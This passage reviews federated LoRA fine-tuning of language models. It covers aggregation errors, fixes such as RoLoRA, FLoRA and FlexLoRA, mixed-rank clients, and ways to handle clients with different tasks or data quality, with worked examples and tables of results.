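$$\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1+B_2)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(A_1+A_2) = \tfrac{1}{4}(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2)$$

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, point out that the extra terms may help neither the clients nor the shared model. $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$ each combine one client's $B$ with the other's $A$, a pairing that nobody trained. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the error:

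$$\tfrac{1}{4}(B_1A_1 - B_1A_2 - B_2A_1 + B_2A_2) = \tfrac{1}{4}(B_1 - B_2)(A_1 - A_2)$$

Suppose each matrix is a single number. One client returns $B = 1$ and $A = 2$, and the other returns $B = 3$ and $A = 0$. Their updates $BA$ are 2 and 0, so the average should be 1. The server instead averages the $B$s to 2 and the $A$s to 1, then multiplies them to get 2. The correct average minus the server's result is 1 − 2 = −1, which matches the formula's (1 − 3)(2 − 0)/4 = −1.

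The error can also appear when the clients' updates are identical. If one client returns (1, 2) and the other returns (−1, −2), both have an update of 2. Averaging each factor separately gives 0 and 0, so the shared model gets no update. This can happen because many pairs of $B$ and $A$ produce the same update. For example, doubling $B$ and halving $A$, or flipping the sign of both, leaves $BA$ unchanged.

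For any number of clients with weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, the error is

$$\sum_k w_k (B_k - \bar{B})(A_k - \bar{A})$$

where $\bar{B}$ and $\bar{A}$ are the weighted averages. The error vanishes if all clients have the same $A$ or all have the same $B$, and several of the repairs below rely on this.

### Why a shared starting point helps

The second example is unlikely in practice, because FedAvg gives every client the same $B$ and $A$ at the start of each round. The clients' matrices then differ only by what they learned in that round. Suppose two clients start at (1, 2) and return (1.1, 2.1) and (0.9, 1.9). Their updates are 2.31 and 1.71, which average to 2.01. The server averages $B$ and $A$ separately and gets 1 × 2 = 2, an error of 0.01. Because the error is a product of two differences, halving both cuts it to a quarter.

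The $A$ matrices also tend to move very little. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B separately on classification and summarisation. $A$ matrices that started from the same random values stayed very similar across the two tasks, while those that started from different values had little in common even on the same task. Most of the learning happened in $B$. A federation that starts from a common $A$ therefore keeps $A_1 - A_2$ small, at least while local training is short. Sun and colleagues expect the error to grow when clients take many steps between rounds or have different data.

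A smaller aggregation error may also not improve accuracy. In *FedPA-LoRA*, Jeon, Her and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter text model, with three clients on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. FlexLoRA, which averages the products themselves, had a smaller aggregation error than plain averaging, but both reached 86.9% accuracy.

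### Repairs when all clients use the same rank

Freezing $A$, which Franklin did to reduce traffic, also removes the error. Sun and colleagues' version, FFA-LoRA, keeps $A$ at its random starting values $A_0$, so the average of the products $B_kA_0$ is exactly the average $B$ times $A_0$. The method is also less affected by the random noise that some privacy protections add.

Freezing $A$ limits the updates an adapter can learn. In a rank-8 adapter for a matrix with 4,096 columns, $A$ computes eight combinations of the layer's 4,096 inputs, and $B$ maps those eight results to the layer's output. Freezing $A$ at its random initial values fixes the combinations before training starts. Suppose a layer has two inputs and a rank-1 adapter with $A$ frozen at $A_0 = (1, 0)$. The adapter responds only to the first input, so if the task depends on the second, no choice of $B$ will help. *Rethinking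 LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) proves more generally that if the best update lies outside the space that $A_0$ allows, a gap remains however long training continues.

**Alternating the matrices.** *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoLoRA, which trains both matrices but never in the same round. In odd rounds, clients freeze $A$ and train and send $B$. In even rounds, they freeze the new average $B$ and train and send $A$. The frozen matrix is identical for every client, so the average is exact, and each round needs about half the usual traffic.

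Chen, Guo and colleagues analysed a simple linear model with a rank-1 adapter. Alternating between the two matrices converges to the right answer, while freezing $A$ at a random direction leaves a share of the initial loss equal to the squared sine of the angle between that direction and the right one. At 60 degrees, three quarters of the loss remains. Freezing $A$ seems to do less harm in large models, where FFA-LoRA often works well, presumably because they offer many ways to fit the same data. A disadvantage of alternation is that each matrix trains in only half of the rounds. Sun and colleagues had found it slow to converge, but in the RoLoRA experiments with 50 clients it converged faster than both plain averaging and FFA-LoRA.

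**Sharing one matrix.** Clients can also train both matrices but send only one. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduces FedSA-LoRA, in which clients share $A$ and keep $B$. Guo, Zeng and colleagues had observed that $A$ was more similar across clients than $B$, and concluded that $A$ holds general knowledge and $B$ holds client-specific knowledge. Ban and Ji's experiment with different starting values undermines that explanation, because it traces the similarity to clients starting from the same values.

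Ban and Ji's Fed-ALoRA therefore shares $B$ and keeps $A$ local. They gave each of eight clients a different language task and tested every client's model on all eight tasks. Sharing $B$ scored 66.3 on average and sharing $A$ scored 44.3, on a scale where 100 means complete word overlap with the reference answer. This is good evidence that $B$ contains more of what clients can learn from each other. Sharing either matrix alone halves the traffic but leaves each client with its own model. That suits personalisation, but if a new hospital joins, the server has no complete adapter to give it.

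**Stacking.** *FLoRA* (2024) avoids averaging altogether. The server places the clients' $B$ matrices side by side and their $A$ matrices on top of one another:

$$\begin{bmatrix} B_1 & B_2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} A_1 \\ A_2 \end{bmatrix} = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

Dividing by the number of clients gives the exact average. Clients add this update to their base model and begin the next round with a new random adapter.

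The stack's rank is the sum of the clients' ranks, so each client's download grows in proportion to the number of clients, and total downloads grow with the square of that number. *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) overstates this growth in traffic by describing it as exponential. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank-8 adapters, the stack becomes as large as the matrix itself at 256 clients. The repeated restarts may also slow learning, because every round discards the adapter that the client has just trained.

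**Correcting the average.** LoRA-FAIR doesn't change how clients train or what they upload. According to *FedLoVA* (2026), the server averages $B$ and $A$ separately, then adds a correction term that brings their product closer to the true average. In the first one-number example, $B$ averaged 2 and $A$ averaged 1, but the target product was 1, so adding −1 to $B$ would fix the result. With larger matrices, the corrected product usually can't match the true average exactly, because an average of many rank-8 updates can have a rank much higher than 8. The correction also requires more computation on the server.

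The table shows the numbers that one client exchanges per round for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with ten clients and rank 8.

| | Upload | Download | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 65,536 | 65,536 | no |
| FFA-LoRA | 32,768 | 32,768 | yes |
| RoLoRA | 32,768 | 32,768 | yes |
| FedSA-LoRA, Fed-ALoRA | 32,768 | 32,768 | no single shared model |
| FLoRA | 65,536 | 655,360 | yes |
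| LoRA-FAIR | 65,536 | 65,536 | closer than plain averaging |

### Clients with different ranks

Clients may need different ranks. A hospital with a slow connection might only manage rank 4 while another can use rank 16, and the server can't average matrices of different shapes. Rank seems to affect traffic more than computing time. In *RBLA+*, Chen, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) ran two language models on three Pixel phones. Reducing the rank from 32 to 4 cut the amount of data to send by 81% to 87%, but cut the time per training step by only 5% to 9%.

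HetLoRA pads smaller adapters with zeros to match the largest, averages them, and cuts the result back to each client's rank. The padding weakens the contribution of high-rank clients. Suppose only one of four clients has a ninth column in $B$ and a ninth row in $A$, each with the single entry 4. Their product is 16, so the average update over four clients should be 4. HetLoRA averages the column and row separately, which reduces each entry to 1 and makes their product 1.

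RBLA, the predecessor of RBLA+, averages each position over only the clients that have it. In the same example, it keeps both 4s and produces 16, as if all four clients had made that update. RBLA therefore gives the clients that did make the update too much influence, whereas zero-padding gives them too little.

Cutting an adapter down to a client's rank causes a separate problem, because the order of the adapter's columns is arbitrary. Suppose the averaged update is a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and a rank-1 client keeps only the first of its two parts. The error is 1 if the part containing the 2 comes first, and 2 if the other part does. Chen, Tavallaie and colleagues show that the same update can also be written so that the error is 5.

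Singular value decomposition (SVD) solves this problem by splitting a matrix into rank-1 parts, ordered from largest to smallest. The sum of the first $r$ parts is the closest rank-$r$ matrix to the original. FlexLoRA uses SVD as follows.

1. The server multiplies each client's $B$ and $A$ and averages the products.
2. It applies SVD to the average.
3. It sends each client as many of the leading parts as that client's rank allows.

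The average is exact until the server reduces its rank, and downloads stay small. But the server has to decompose a matrix as large as the original weight matrix, for every layer with an adapter, in every round. Zhang, Hu and Xu (2026) found in *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* that this nearly doubled training time. Clients also get back matrices that may be very different from the ones they trained, even if their product is similar, and this can disrupt training.

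Three methods from 2026 try to avoid these drawbacks. Fed-PLoRA, from Zhang, Hu and Xu, treats a rank-16 adapter as 16 rank-1 adapters. In each round, a client with rank 4 picks four of them at random to train and adds the other twelve to its frozen weights, so it still benefits from them. The server averages each rank-1 adapter over the clients that trained it. The client uploads only the four adapters it trained, but it has to download all 16. The separate-averaging error remains within each rank-1 adapter.

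In FedPA-LoRA, clients keep their own $B_k$ and $A_k$ from one round to the next. The server sends a global adapter, $B_g$ and $A_g$, and each client adds a penalty to its loss for moving away from it:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|B_kA_k - B_gA_g\|^2$$

This resembles FedProx, except that the penalty compares products, so the two adapters can have different ranks. The server averages the products, as in FlexLoRA, but finds the leading parts without building the full matrix. With ten rank-8 clients, it decomposes an 80 × 80 matrix instead of a 4,096 × 4,096 one, which avoids FlexLoRA's long computing time.

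RBLA+ uses a similar shortcut to order the parts by size before cutting. It also corrects for the scaling factor by which LoRA software multiplies $BA$. This factor often depends on the rank, and if a client's factor is four times the server's, an uncorrected update would be four times too strong. However, RBLA+ still averages $B$ and $A$ separately, so the average is slightly wrong even though RBLA+ cuts it in the best possible way.

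### Results on instruction data

Ban and Ji's test with eight clients is the closest to federated instruction tuning. The tasks came from FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions, and all clients used rank 8. The table gives each method's average word overlap with the reference answers when each client's model is tested on its own task. The last column combines uploads and downloads.

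| | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B | Millions of parameters sent per client per round (LLaMA2-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 79.7 | 82.8 | 0 |
| Plain averaging (FedIT) | 82.5 | 82.8 | 8.4 |
| FedSA-LoRA | 81.2 | 83.7 | 4.2 |
| Fed-ALoRA | 82.5 | 84.3 | 4.2 |

Fed-ALoRA tied with plain averaging on one model and beat it by 1.5 points on the other, so the halved traffic is a more dependable benefit than the higher score. In a second test, the clients' ranks varied from 8 to 64, which Fed-ALoRA can handle by splitting $B$ into two smaller matrices. With LLaMA2-7B, it scored 82.5 and sent 12 million parameters. Zero-padding scored 82.3 and sent 49 million, and FLoRA scored 80.5 and sent 142 million.

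Zhang, Hu and Xu used a larger and more varied dataset, Natural Instructions, with a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters. The server sampled 10% of the clients in each round. In the uneven version, each client had only 20 of the 613 tasks. Scores again measure overlap with the reference answers.

| | Clients' ranks | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | none | 33.8 | 33.8 |
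| Plain averaging | all 16 | 66.9 | 61.3 |
| Plain averaging | all 8 | 64.5 | 60.6 |
| Fed-PLoRA | 1 to 16, average 8 | 65.0 | 60.8 |
| FlexLoRA | 1 to 16, average 8 | 59.1 | 53.5 |
| HetLoRA | 1 to 16, average 8 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| FLoRA | 1 to 16, average 8 | 33.8 | 33.8 |

Plain averaging at rank 8 practically tied with Fed-PLoRA and beat the other three methods, but it requires even the weakest clients to train at rank 8. FLoRA scored exactly the same as the untuned model in all three runs, which suggests its updates had no effect in this setup, so the result is weak evidence about stacking in general. On financial data with Llama-3.1-8B, Fed-PLoRA averaged 53.3 and plain averaging at the higher rank averaged 52.2, a gap about as large as the variation between runs.

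Some results favour the repairs more clearly. With LLaMA-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Sun and colleagues got 17.1% with FFA-LoRA and 15.7% with plain averaging. Chen, Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on eight sets of commonsense questions with 50 clients. The mean score was about 43% for RoLoRA, 33% for plain averaging and 18% for FFA-LoRA. But on PIQA, where each question has two options and guessing would score 50%, plain averaging scored 33%. The models apparently often failed to produce a valid answer, so RoLoRA's 10-point lead over plain averaging may mostly reflect that it learned the answer format sooner.

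### Results on classification tasks

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from GLUE, a collection of short text-classification tasks, and from models much smaller than today's assistants. The gains in these tests are often larger but also vary more. Two of the papers tested RoBERTa-large on MNLI with rank-4 adapters and the same numbers of clients. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | Chen, Guo: 3 clients | Chen, Guo: 50 clients | Jeon: 3 clients | Jeon: 50 clients |
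|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.2 | 52.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 |
| FFA-LoRA | 84.6 | 70.0 | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| RoLoRA | 85.7 | 83.0 | 86.2 | 88.2 |

With three clients, the papers agree closely, and plain averaging is slightly ahead of RoLoRA. With 50 clients, RoLoRA leads by 30 points in one paper and by half a point in the other. Having many clients therefore isn't enough to make plain averaging fail. Some other part of the training setup must have contributed to the collapse, and better tuning might have prevented it.

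Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that plain averaging is sometimes unstable. Over 20 runs on MNLI with three clients and very uneven data, plain averaging had a mean accuracy of 82.0% with a standard deviation of 10.7 points, while FFA-LoRA had a mean of 85.1% with a standard deviation of 1.1. A few failed runs probably account for much of the difference. When the clients had similar data, FFA-LoRA's lead was only 0.2 points. In *Decentralized Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, freezing $A$ lowered average accuracy by 2 to 3 points with ten clients that exchange adapters without a central server.

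FedPA-LoRA appears to have the largest lead in equal-rank tests. It averaged 91.5% on five GLUE tasks with ten clients, while RoLoRA averaged 86.6% and plain averaging 85.2%. However, each client also kept its own classification head, the final layer that turns the model's output into a label. This is a big advantage when clients have different proportions of each label. In a three-client test on MNLI, FedPA-LoRA scored 90.6% with local heads and 87.1% without them, compared with 86.9% for plain averaging. An assistant that writes text has no such head, but Jeon and colleagues also tested Llama 3-8B, and FedPA-LoRA again did best, with 46.7% on the mathematics test GSM8K and 41.2% on the programming test HumanEval.

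Results for unequal ranks depend heavily on who ran the test. The next table lists results from Zhang, Hu and Xu (BERT-base), Jeon and colleagues (RoBERTa-large), and Chen, Tavallaie and colleagues (Tiny-BERT). Scores can be compared only within a column.

| | BERT-base, six GLUE tasks | RoBERTa-large, five GLUE tasks | Tiny-BERT, MNLI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HetLoRA or zero-padding | 73.6 | 85.4 | 62.3 |
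| FlexLoRA | 65.3 | 76.2 | 61.7 |
| FLoRA | 47.8 | | 65.3 |
| Fed-PLoRA | 79.9 | 77.6 | |
| FedPA-LoRA | | 92.3 | |
| RBLA+ | | | 65.2 |

Fed-PLoRA beat HetLoRA by 6 points in the Fed-PLoRA paper but lost to it by 8 in the FedPA-LoRA paper. FLoRA was far behind in the first column and narrowly ahead in the third, where it needed ten times as much download traffic as RBLA+. FlexLoRA did worse than zero-padding in all three tests, even though its average is more accurate. Reducing the aggregation error evidently isn't enough to improve results if the method disrupts the clients' training in other ways.

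### When to use plain averaging

Plain averaging is a sensible default if all clients use the same rank, start each round from the same adapter and train for a moderate number of steps. In the instruction tests where the models clearly worked, the best repair scored only 0 to 1.5 points higher than plain averaging, a difference that three hospitals with similar notes are unlikely to notice.

A team can also measure the error directly, because the server already has every client's $B$ and $A$ and can compare the true average update with the product of the averaged matrices. If they differ by only a few per cent, there is little error to correct. If the difference is large, or if accuracy varies a lot between runs, shorter local training and a lower learning rate are the simplest changes to try. RoLoRA is a good next step because it removes the error, keeps a single shared model and halves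 the traffic per round.

Slow connections are a reason to use RoLoRA or Fed-ALoRA even when plain averaging is accurate enough. For clients with different budgets, the simplest option is to use one rank that the weakest client can handle. On Natural Instructions, rank 8 for every client did as well as the best mixture of ranks. If the weakest client can handle only rank 1 or 2, Fed-PLoRA has the best results so far on instruction data, though these are self-reported.

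## Clients with different tasks, domains and languages

Clients may be trying to teach a model different things, so accurate averaging doesn't guarantee a useful model. A hospital that trains a model with a bank and a software company might get a better all-round assistant or one that is worse at reading clinical notes, and experiments have produced both results.

### How instruction data differ

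The differences between clients that Zhang and colleagues list include task, language, domain, complexity, emotional tone and culture. When they divided the Dolly-15k instructions among ten simulated clients, some clients had no examples of certain task types. The table shows how the main differences are likely to affect a client's update.

| Difference | Example | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|
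| Task | summarising letters or extracting drug names | teaches a different kind of output |
| Domain | cardiology or banking | favours different vocabulary and facts |
| Language | Spanish notes or Polish notes | favours different words, and a rare language has little weight in the average |
| Style | summaries in bullet points or in full sentences | pushes the same instruction towards different responses |
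| Quality | careful or hasty annotation | teaches some mistakes |
| Amount | 300 examples or 30,000 | is noisier for the small client and has a lower weight |

Clients conflict most directly when they expect different styles of response to the same instruction. A language model can respond differently to different instructions, so learning to summarise letters need not interfere with learning to list drugs. But if two hospitals both use the instruction "summarise this letter" and only one expects bullet points, a single model can't satisfy both.

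Better optimisation doesn't remove such a conflict. In the earlier one-parameter example, the clients' losses were $(\theta-10)^2$ and $4\theta^2$. SCAFFOLD can find the pooled optimum at $\theta = 2$, where the clients' losses are 64 and 16. Each client could reach a loss of 0 with its own model.

### Whether variety helps or hurts

Zhang and colleagues argue that variety is an advantage, because a model trained on many kinds of instruction handles new ones better. The opposing argument is that updates from different tasks change the shared adapter in conflicting ways, so it does each task less well. Zhang and colleagues' FedIT results can't show which argument is right, because they don't separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of training.

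Ye and colleagues tested this with four clients, each holding 5,000 examples from one field. They trained a separate model on each client's data and a shared model across all four clients with FedAvg. The finance scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, and the maths and programming scores are the share of problems solved.

| Training data | General (MT-Bench, first turn) | Maths (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Finance (FPB) | Mean rank |
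|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 4.288 | 0.061 | 0.134 | 0.220 | 3.0 |
| Maths only | 4.213 | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.420 | 2.5 |
| Programming only | 4.100 | 0.052 | 0.165 | 0.511 | 3.25 |
| Finance only | 2.213 | 0.055 | 0.122 | 0.834 | 3.75 |
| All four, federated | 4.600 | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.805 | 1.75 |

(Ye and colleagues give lower mean ranks, such as 1.4 for the shared model, apparently because they divided the sum of four ranks by five. The order is the same.)

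The shared model performed best overall and even outscored the general client at general conversation, but it scored below the specialist in each of the three specialist fields. The most serious gap was in maths, where it scored 27% below the specialist. The gap in programming was only about five of HumanEval's 164 problems and could be due to chance.

A second experiment shows how hard it is to predict which clients will benefit from sharing an adapter. In *Dual-Personalizing Adapter for Federated Foundation Models*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2024) gave each of eight clients a different language task with 300 training examples, then repeated the experiment with a second set of eight tasks. A shared adapter scored higher on average than local training, 77.5 to 76.6 in the first set and 72.1 to 68.6 in the second, but local training did better on 7 of the 16 tasks. On paraphrasing, which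 was in both sets, sharing lowered the score by 5.5 points in the first and raised it by 11 in the second.

In *Flow of Knowledge*, tuning on English medical questions also improved answers to Chinese ones, so language differences may be less of an obstacle than they seem. But Zhang and colleagues warn that a shared model may perform poorly in languages with little instruction data, which an average score across all clients would hide.

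### Whether a specialist should join

In Ye and colleagues' experiment, joining the federation lowered the finance client's score on its own task by 0.029 but more than doubled its score for general conversation. The local finance model probably converses badly because its training responses were sentiment labels of about three tokens. The local model would be better for a bank that only wants to label news, and the shared one for a bank that wants an assistant for its staff.

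The choice of partners also matters. In the separate finance experiment, 50 clients, all working in finance, held about 200 examples each, and federated training raised the F1 score on the same test from 0.760 to 0.850. By contrast, a client with 5,000 examples lost a little by training with partners in other fields. The experiments differ in both the amount of data and the choice of partners, so they don't show which matters more.

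A client that joins federated training doesn't have to use the resulting model. A client with a specialized task or domain can also train a local model, compare the two on its own test questions and keep the better one. Taking part still uses some computing time and network traffic, and the client's updates may reveal information about its data.

### A shared adapter and a private one

Clients can also keep some of their parameters private. In both versions of FedDPA, a method that Yang and colleagues propose, each client has a shared adapter, which the server averages as usual, and a private adapter, which the client never sends.

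- FedDPA-F finishes the federated rounds first. Each client then copies the shared adapter and continues training the copy on its own data.
- FedDPA-T trains both adapters in every round. The client freezes the shared adapter while it trains the private one.

When the client uses the model, FedDPA combines the two adapters. For a layer with input $h$, frozen weights $W$, shared update $\Delta_g$ and private update $\Delta_l$, the output is

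$$Wh + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_g h + \alpha\,\Delta_l h$$

FedDPA sets $\alpha$, the private adapter's weight, separately for each instruction. It uses the model's internal representations to compare the instruction with five random examples from the client's training data, then multiplies the average similarity by a constant of at most 1. With a constant of 0.5, an average similarity of 0.8 gives the private adapter a weight of 0.4. For an unfamiliar instruction with an average similarity of 0.2, the weight falls to 0.1, and the shared adapter has most of the influence on the output.

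The table shows word overlap with the reference answers for models based on LLaMA-7B. The "all tasks" columns show how every client's model did on all eight tasks in its set.

| | Own task, set 1 | Own task, set 2 | All tasks, set 1 | All tasks, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 76.6 | 68.6 | 42.9 | 40.9 |
| One shared adapter (FedIT) | 77.5 | 72.1 | 77.5 | 72.1 |
| FedDPA-F | 79.5 | 73.5 | 77.1 | 71.6 |
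| FedDPA-T | 80.2 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 71.3 |

Private adapters scored 1.4 to 3.3 points higher than the shared adapter on each client's own task, and at most 2 points lower across all tasks. FedDPA-T depends heavily on choosing the weight $\alpha$ for each instruction. When $\alpha$ was fixed, its scores across all tasks fell to 60.1 and 63.6. It also did worse than FedDPA-F when Yang and colleagues increased the number of clients to 40, possibly because the private adapters overfitted their small datasets.

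*FedALT* (2025) criticises FedDPA because clients with different tasks still interfere with one another while the shared adapter trains, and because the length of each training phase is hard to tune. In FedALT, each client trains its own adapter alongside another that contains what the other clients have learned. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* applies a similar split between shared and private parameters to preference training.

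### Grouping similar clients

If clients fall into groups, such as five hospitals and five banks, each group can train its own shared adapter. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning*, compared one averaged adapter with four separate adapters that each client could combine. The averaged adapter did much worse when each of four clients had a different classification task, but it did better when all four had the same task, so splitting similar clients wastes data.

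Their method, FedLEASE, finds the groups without seeing any text.

1. Each client briefly trains an adapter on its own data and sends it to the server.
2. The server measures the distance between every two clients as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their $B$ matrices, averaged over layers.
3. It tries different numbers of groups, merging the closest clients first.
4. It picks the number with the best average silhouette score and averages the adapters within each group to start federated training.

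The silhouette score measures how well a client fits its group. If $a$ is the client's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A hospital at distance 0.2 from the other hospitals and 0.8 from the banks scores 0.75. If both distances were 0.5, it would score 0, which means that the grouping doesn't distinguish the hospital from the banks.

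FedLEASE compares clients by their $B$ matrices because, in a test with two tasks, clients with the same task had similar $B$ matrices, while the $A$ matrices showed no such pattern. The comparison is only reliable if all clients start from the same $A$, because otherwise very different $B$ matrices can produce the same update. Wang and colleagues consider only splits into two or more groups, so FedLEASE can't put all clients in one group, and that option would need a separate test.

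After the clients are grouped, a small network called a router lets each client add other groups' adapters to its own. In Wang and colleagues' tests, some clients did best with two adapters and others with three or four.

### Exchanging only part of an adapter between domains

Completely separate groups can't learn from one another. Xu, Shu and colleagues (2024) tried to allow some exchange in *DoFIT* after finding that plain averaging across domains lowered accuracy. Finance clients training together averaged 77.8% accuracy on four financial tests, but this fell to 76.1% when clients with general instructions joined.

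DoFIT gives each domain its own server and adds a central server that connects them.

1. Each domain server averages its own clients' adapters.
2. It ranks all the $B$ and $A$ matrices by the sum of their squared entries, on the assumption that larger matrices matter more, and sends the top $k$ to the central server.
3. The central server averages only the matrices that every domain sent.
4. Each domain server makes a small change to its copies of those matrices, based on the central average, and leaves the others alone.

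If $B$ is a domain's matrix and $\tilde{B}$ is the central average, step 4 replaces $B$ with

$$B + \alpha\,\frac{|\tilde{B}-B|}{\|\tilde{B}-B\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The published formula takes the absolute value of each difference, so it raises every entry that differs. If the domain's value is 0.5 and the central average is 0.4, the change moves the value further away from the average. It is therefore unclear how this step passes on knowledge from the other domain.

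The evidence for DoFIT is weak overall. It scored 79.7% on the financial tests, 3.6 points better than plain averaging across domains, but its adapters were attached to a different part of the network. With adapters in the same place, finance clients alone scored 78.2%, so the general clients added 1.5 points. DoFIT's score varied by more than that with the number of finance clients. It was 74.8% with 40 clients, but between 78.8% and 79.7% with 25, 50, 60 or 75. On medical questions, Xu and colleagues report a rise from 21.6% to 25.5% on MedMCQA, but guessing would score 25% because each question has four options.

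### Clients whose own data mix several tasks

A hospital may summarise letters, extract drug names and answer patients' questions. Its update mixes all three tasks, so the hospital doesn't fit neatly into any one group of clients. *FedWeave* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups parts of clients' datasets instead of whole clients.

1. Each client uses the frozen model to turn its examples into vectors and sorts similar ones into buckets. It needs no task labels.
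2. It briefly trains an adapter on each bucket and sends the resulting $B$ matrices to the server.
3. The server matches similar buckets across clients and creates one adapter, called an expert, for each group of buckets.
4. In each round, clients train the experts on batches that come from one bucket at a time. They also train a router, which learns how much weight each expert should have for a given instruction.
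5. The server averages each expert using the number of matching examples as weights, and averages the router using each client's total number of examples.

Suppose one hospital has 800 letters and 200 drug lists, and another has 100 letters and 900 drug lists. The first hospital gets a weight of 0.89 for the letter expert and 0.18 for the drug expert. Each hospital gets a weight of 0.5 for the router. The router has to train on mixed data to learn to tell tasks apart, because a router trained only on letters can learn to pick the letter expert every time.

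Duan and colleagues divided 8,000 examples among 20 clients in uneven mixtures of four tasks: text editing, school mathematics, tweet sentiment and science questions. All three methods in the table had about the same total adapter capacity, and the scores are averages over the four tasks and three runs.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter (FedIT) | 56.7 | 48.4 |
| Groups of whole clients (FedLEASE) | 56.5 | 47.6 |
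| FedWeave | 58.7 | 51.6 |

Grouping whole clients was no better than sharing one adapter, as expected when each client's data are mixed. FedWeave beat both by 2 to 4 points. With Llama, training a separate copy of the router on each bucket reduced FedWeave's score to 55.8, below that of the single shared adapter. Running only the expert with the highest weight cut FedWeave's response time by a third and lowered its score by just 0.1 points.

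The method depends on grouping examples correctly. In the main runs, about 95% of examples ended up in a group dominated by their own task. When a different clustering algorithm failed to separate the tasks, the score dropped to 56.8, almost the same as with one shared adapter. Tweets and mathematics problems are easy to tell apart, but a hospital's tasks may not be. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models and artificial mixtures, and that the $B$ matrices that clients send for matching have no privacy protection.

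### When collaboration reduces error

These methods find partners by experiment. He, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*, analyse mathematically which clients can benefit from one another. They define a collaborative set of clients whose $A$ matrices, after an adjustment for equivalent ways of writing the same adapter, all lie close to a common $A$:

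$$\|A_k - A\| \le \delta$$

Clients in the set therefore adapt to roughly the same combinations of a layer's inputs, although their $B$ matrices may use these combinations differently. The analysis keeps each client's own estimate for the shared combinations and averages the estimates across clients for everything else.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, and ten clients need different weights for the first input but the same weight for the second. Each client's estimate of either weight has an expected squared error of 1, from independent noise. Averaging only the second weight over the ten clients cuts its error to 0.1, so each client's total error falls from 2 to 1.1. Now suppose one client's correct second weight is 1.5 away from the average of the ten correct values. Averaging gives this client an error of 1.5² + 0.1 = 2.35 for that weight, but training alone gives it an error of 1, so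 it should keep at least this weight out of the averaging.

In general, averaging with partners helps a client if it removes more noise than the error added by differences between the partners and by estimating what they share. Clients with little data have the most to gain because their own estimates are noisy, which fits the finance results above.

He and colleagues turn this into a method called CLAIR. The server computes the difference between each pair of clients' adapted weights, which cancels the base model. It then separates these differences into a simple pattern that most clients share and large deviations that involve only a few clients, and excludes those few. In a test with small models that learned to copy text, CLAIR identified the unsuitable client, and the other clients did better than with local training or FedAvg.

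Copying text is very different from instruction tuning, and the assumption about $A$ is questionable for language models. Ban and Ji found that $A$ matrices stay similar when clients merely start from the same values, so similar $A$s may not indicate compatible tasks. FedLEASE compares $B$ matrices instead, for a similar reason. He et al. note that a version of their analysis for a shared $B$ would work the same way.

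### Unequal data quality

A client can also be a poor partner because its examples are bad. In centralised training, a developer can score all the examples and remove the worst. Ye and colleagues point out that this is harder in a federation, because nobody can see the whole dataset to choose a cut-off.

*Data Quality Control in Federated Instruction-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) presents FedDQC, which scores an example by how well the response matches the instruction. A client can estimate this without a human reviewer by measuring how much the instruction helps the model predict the response. If the average loss per token is 2.0 without the instruction and 1.2 with it, the score is 0.8. If the response answers a different question, the instruction hardly helps and the score is close to 0.

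Clients that filter their examples by quality score should usually all use the same cut-off. Suppose one hospital has 900 good examples and 100 bad ones, and another has 300 good and 700 bad. If each keeps its best half, then even with perfect scores the first discards 400 good examples and the second keeps 200 bad ones. A common cut-off would keep all 1,200 good examples and no bad ones. The hospitals could choose it without sharing text if both score their examples with the same base model and send the server only the number of examples in each score range. The server should then weight each hospital by the number of examples it keeps, which gives 0.75 and 0.25 instead of equal weights.

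Such scores depend on the base model's abilities. A model that is weak in Polish may give good Polish examples low scores, so it is safer to set a separate cut-off for each language and task. A filter that checks whether a response matches its prompt also won't catch harmful examples, since detailed bomb-making instructions match a request for them.

### Choosing between one model, groups and personal models

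The evidence favours starting with one shared model and adding complexity only for clients that lose by it. A federation could proceed as follows.

1. Each client sets aside test examples from its own work and trains a local model as a baseline. With 200 test examples and accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 3 points, so small differences shouldn't decide anything.
2. The clients agree on a template and response style, filter out poor examples and train one shared adapter. If it matches or beats the local model for every client, they keep it.
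3. Any client that does worse continues training a copy of the shared adapter on its own data, as in FedDPA-F. This needs no further communication and is often enough for a specialist.
4. If several clients still do worse and have similar work, they train a shared adapter as a group. They should compare it with the original shared adapter, because a small group may lose more from having less data than it gains from similarity.
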